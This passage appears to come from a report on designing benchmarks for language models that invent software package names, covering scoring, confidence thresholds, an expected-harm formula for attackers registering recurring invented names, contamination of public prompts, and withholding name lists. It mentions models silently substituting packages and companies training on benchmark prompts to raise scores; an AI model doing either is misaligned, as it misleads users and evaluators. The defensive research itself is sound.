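Every model should attempt the tasks without tools, then with a registry lookup, and then as an agent that can search the web and install packages on the isolated machine. When the relevant package is recent, a model without tools does well if it recommends an older one that works or expresses doubt. An agent should be able to find the new package. Evaluators should also record whether an agent looked up the name and whether it expressed doubt before or after installing the package.

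A model should get credit for offering a useful real alternative to a planted name if it tells the user about the change. *Refusing the Impossible* counts a silent replacement as a failure because the user may believe they have what they asked for.

Usefulness is harder to measure. Djire and colleagues compared package descriptions. They also removed the invented names from each list, had the same model write code with the remaining packages, and checked which ones it used. But a model may use an unhelpful package only because it has just recommended that package. Running the code against tests would be more reliable.

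The benchmark would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between invention rates of 4% and 5%, evaluators need about 6,700 package mentions per model, and more if many of the mentions come from the same prompts. Because results vary so much between prompts, adding new prompts improves the estimate more than repeating old ones.

### Scoring confidence and refusals

Evaluators can use the Brier score to compare the stated probabilities with the values of y. They should publish the score with the share of suitable names, because the score partly depends on that share.

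A company deciding when to let an agent act alone also needs to know how many mistakes remain if the agent acts only on its more confident answers. For a confidence threshold t, let A(t) be the number of solvable tasks that the model answers with confidence of at least t, and W(t) the number of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(t) = A(t) / number of solvable tasks

error rate(t) = W(t) / A(t)

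If an answer needs several packages, its confidence is the lowest confidence assigned to any of them. Plotting the error rate against coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers, shows how much extra caution would reduce errors.

Suppose two models answer all 1,000 solvable tasks and each gets 40 wrong. The first gives at least 95% confidence to 800 answers, and eight of those are wrong, so its error rate is 1% at 80% coverage. The second gives 95% confidence to every answer, so a random 800 of them would include about 32 wrong ones, and reducing coverage wouldn't lower its error rate. Only the first model could safely do most of the work alone, even though both have the same overall error rate.

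Coverage has to be a share of tasks, not of the packages the model named. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by answering only the easiest ones.

The rate of wrongful refusals is the share of solvable controls that the model declines. Cases where it gives no answer should be reported separately, although the user gets nothing either way. In *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M3 wrongly refused none of the 91 controls but ran out of tokens before answering eight of them.

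### Fewer invented names, more harm

A benchmark of risk also has to consider how often each invented name comes back. The expected harm is

H = L × Σ nᵢ × aᵢ × (1 − wᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the model mentions invented name i, aᵢ is the probability that an attacker has registered it, and wᵢ is the share of mentions in which the model's uncertainty prevents the installation. L is the average loss from one malicious installation. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a developer or agent installs every package unless the model's uncertainty prevents it.

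In this made-up example, each model mentions 10,000 packages. Model A invents four names that appear 40 times each and 40 names that appear once each. Model B invents 400 names that appear once each. The last three rows give the expected number of malicious installations, which is H divided by L.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Different invented names | 44 | 400 |
| Invented mentions | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
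| Every name has a 1% chance of being registered by an attacker | 2 | 4 |
| The chance is 20% for A's four repeated names and 1% for the rest | 32.4 | 4 |
| As above, but A's doubt prevents 90% of installations under its repeated names | 3.6 | 4 |

Model A invents packages half as often as model B. If attackers choose among the invented names at random, A's expected harm is also half of B's. But if they favour names that recur, A's expected harm is about eight times B's. If A flags four well-chosen names as doubtful, its expected harm falls below B's, even though it still invents the same packages.

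The result depends on aᵢ, which nobody has measured well. A benchmark should therefore report the expected harm both for attackers who choose package names at random and for attackers who choose them carefully.

Evaluators should count how often a made-up package name recurs across different prompts. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often a name recurred when they reran the same prompt, but an attacker needs it to appear when other developers ask similar questions in their own words.

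### Public prompts and changing models

Public prompts can end up in the training data of later models, or a company could deliberately train its model on them. Either would improve the model's score without making the model safer on new requests. Churilov reused public prompts and didn't test new ones for comparison.

Keeping some prompts private would help. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on private ones of the same kind, it has probably learned from the public set. Evaluators could also write new tasks every year, perhaps with a tool like HFuzzer, and keep a small fixed set to measure change over time.

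*Refusing the Impossible* argues that its planted names avoid this problem because no correct solution using a fictional package can appear in training data. That was true when the researchers wrote the prompts, but they have since published the prompts, so a future model could learn that these particular packages don't exist and still accept other invented names.

Models can also change without notice. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general name that DeepSeek can point to any model. During the same period, the service's responses identified the model as deepseek-v4-flash, so he can't be certain which one he tested. Providers may withdraw a model too, as happened with MiniMax-M2.7 after *Refusing the Impossible* tested it.

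Evaluators should request a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and save the model name returned with each response. They could also run the same small set of prompts at the start and end of the test, since a large difference in the results would suggest the model had changed. With open models, they can keep the exact files so others can repeat the test years later.

### Sharing results without publishing the names

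A benchmark of invented packages produces a list that attackers could use. Churilov warned PyPI's security team and Socket. He also tried to reach npm, but its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal sent him to a bug-bounty programme that didn't suit academic research.

His accidental release shows how hard it is to take such a list back. By the time he noticed the mistake on 23 July, almost three months later, an open research archive had also stored a copy. Three days later, somebody made the copy that is still online. In August he deleted the list from the current version of the repository, but anyone could still find it in older versions and in the archive. He didn't remove it from the repository's history or restrict the archived files until 7 November.

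Researchers can reduce this risk by always storing the names separately from the code they intend to publish. Before every release, a program can check the public files for names on the private list. This would also catch names in examples, tables and saved model responses.

Churilov's current version gives rates, categories and counts. Its only examples of invented names have npm prefixes that outsiders can't publish under. This limits the examples to JavaScript, because PyPI has no such prefixes. He shares the full responses only with verified researchers who ask for them. Two teams that want to compare their lists could exchange keyed hashes, which are scrambled versions of the names that only holders of a secret key can produce.

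Anyone can run public prompts through the same models, so withholding the list doesn't keep the names secret. The registries should therefore receive the names before the results come out, so they can block the most frequent ones.
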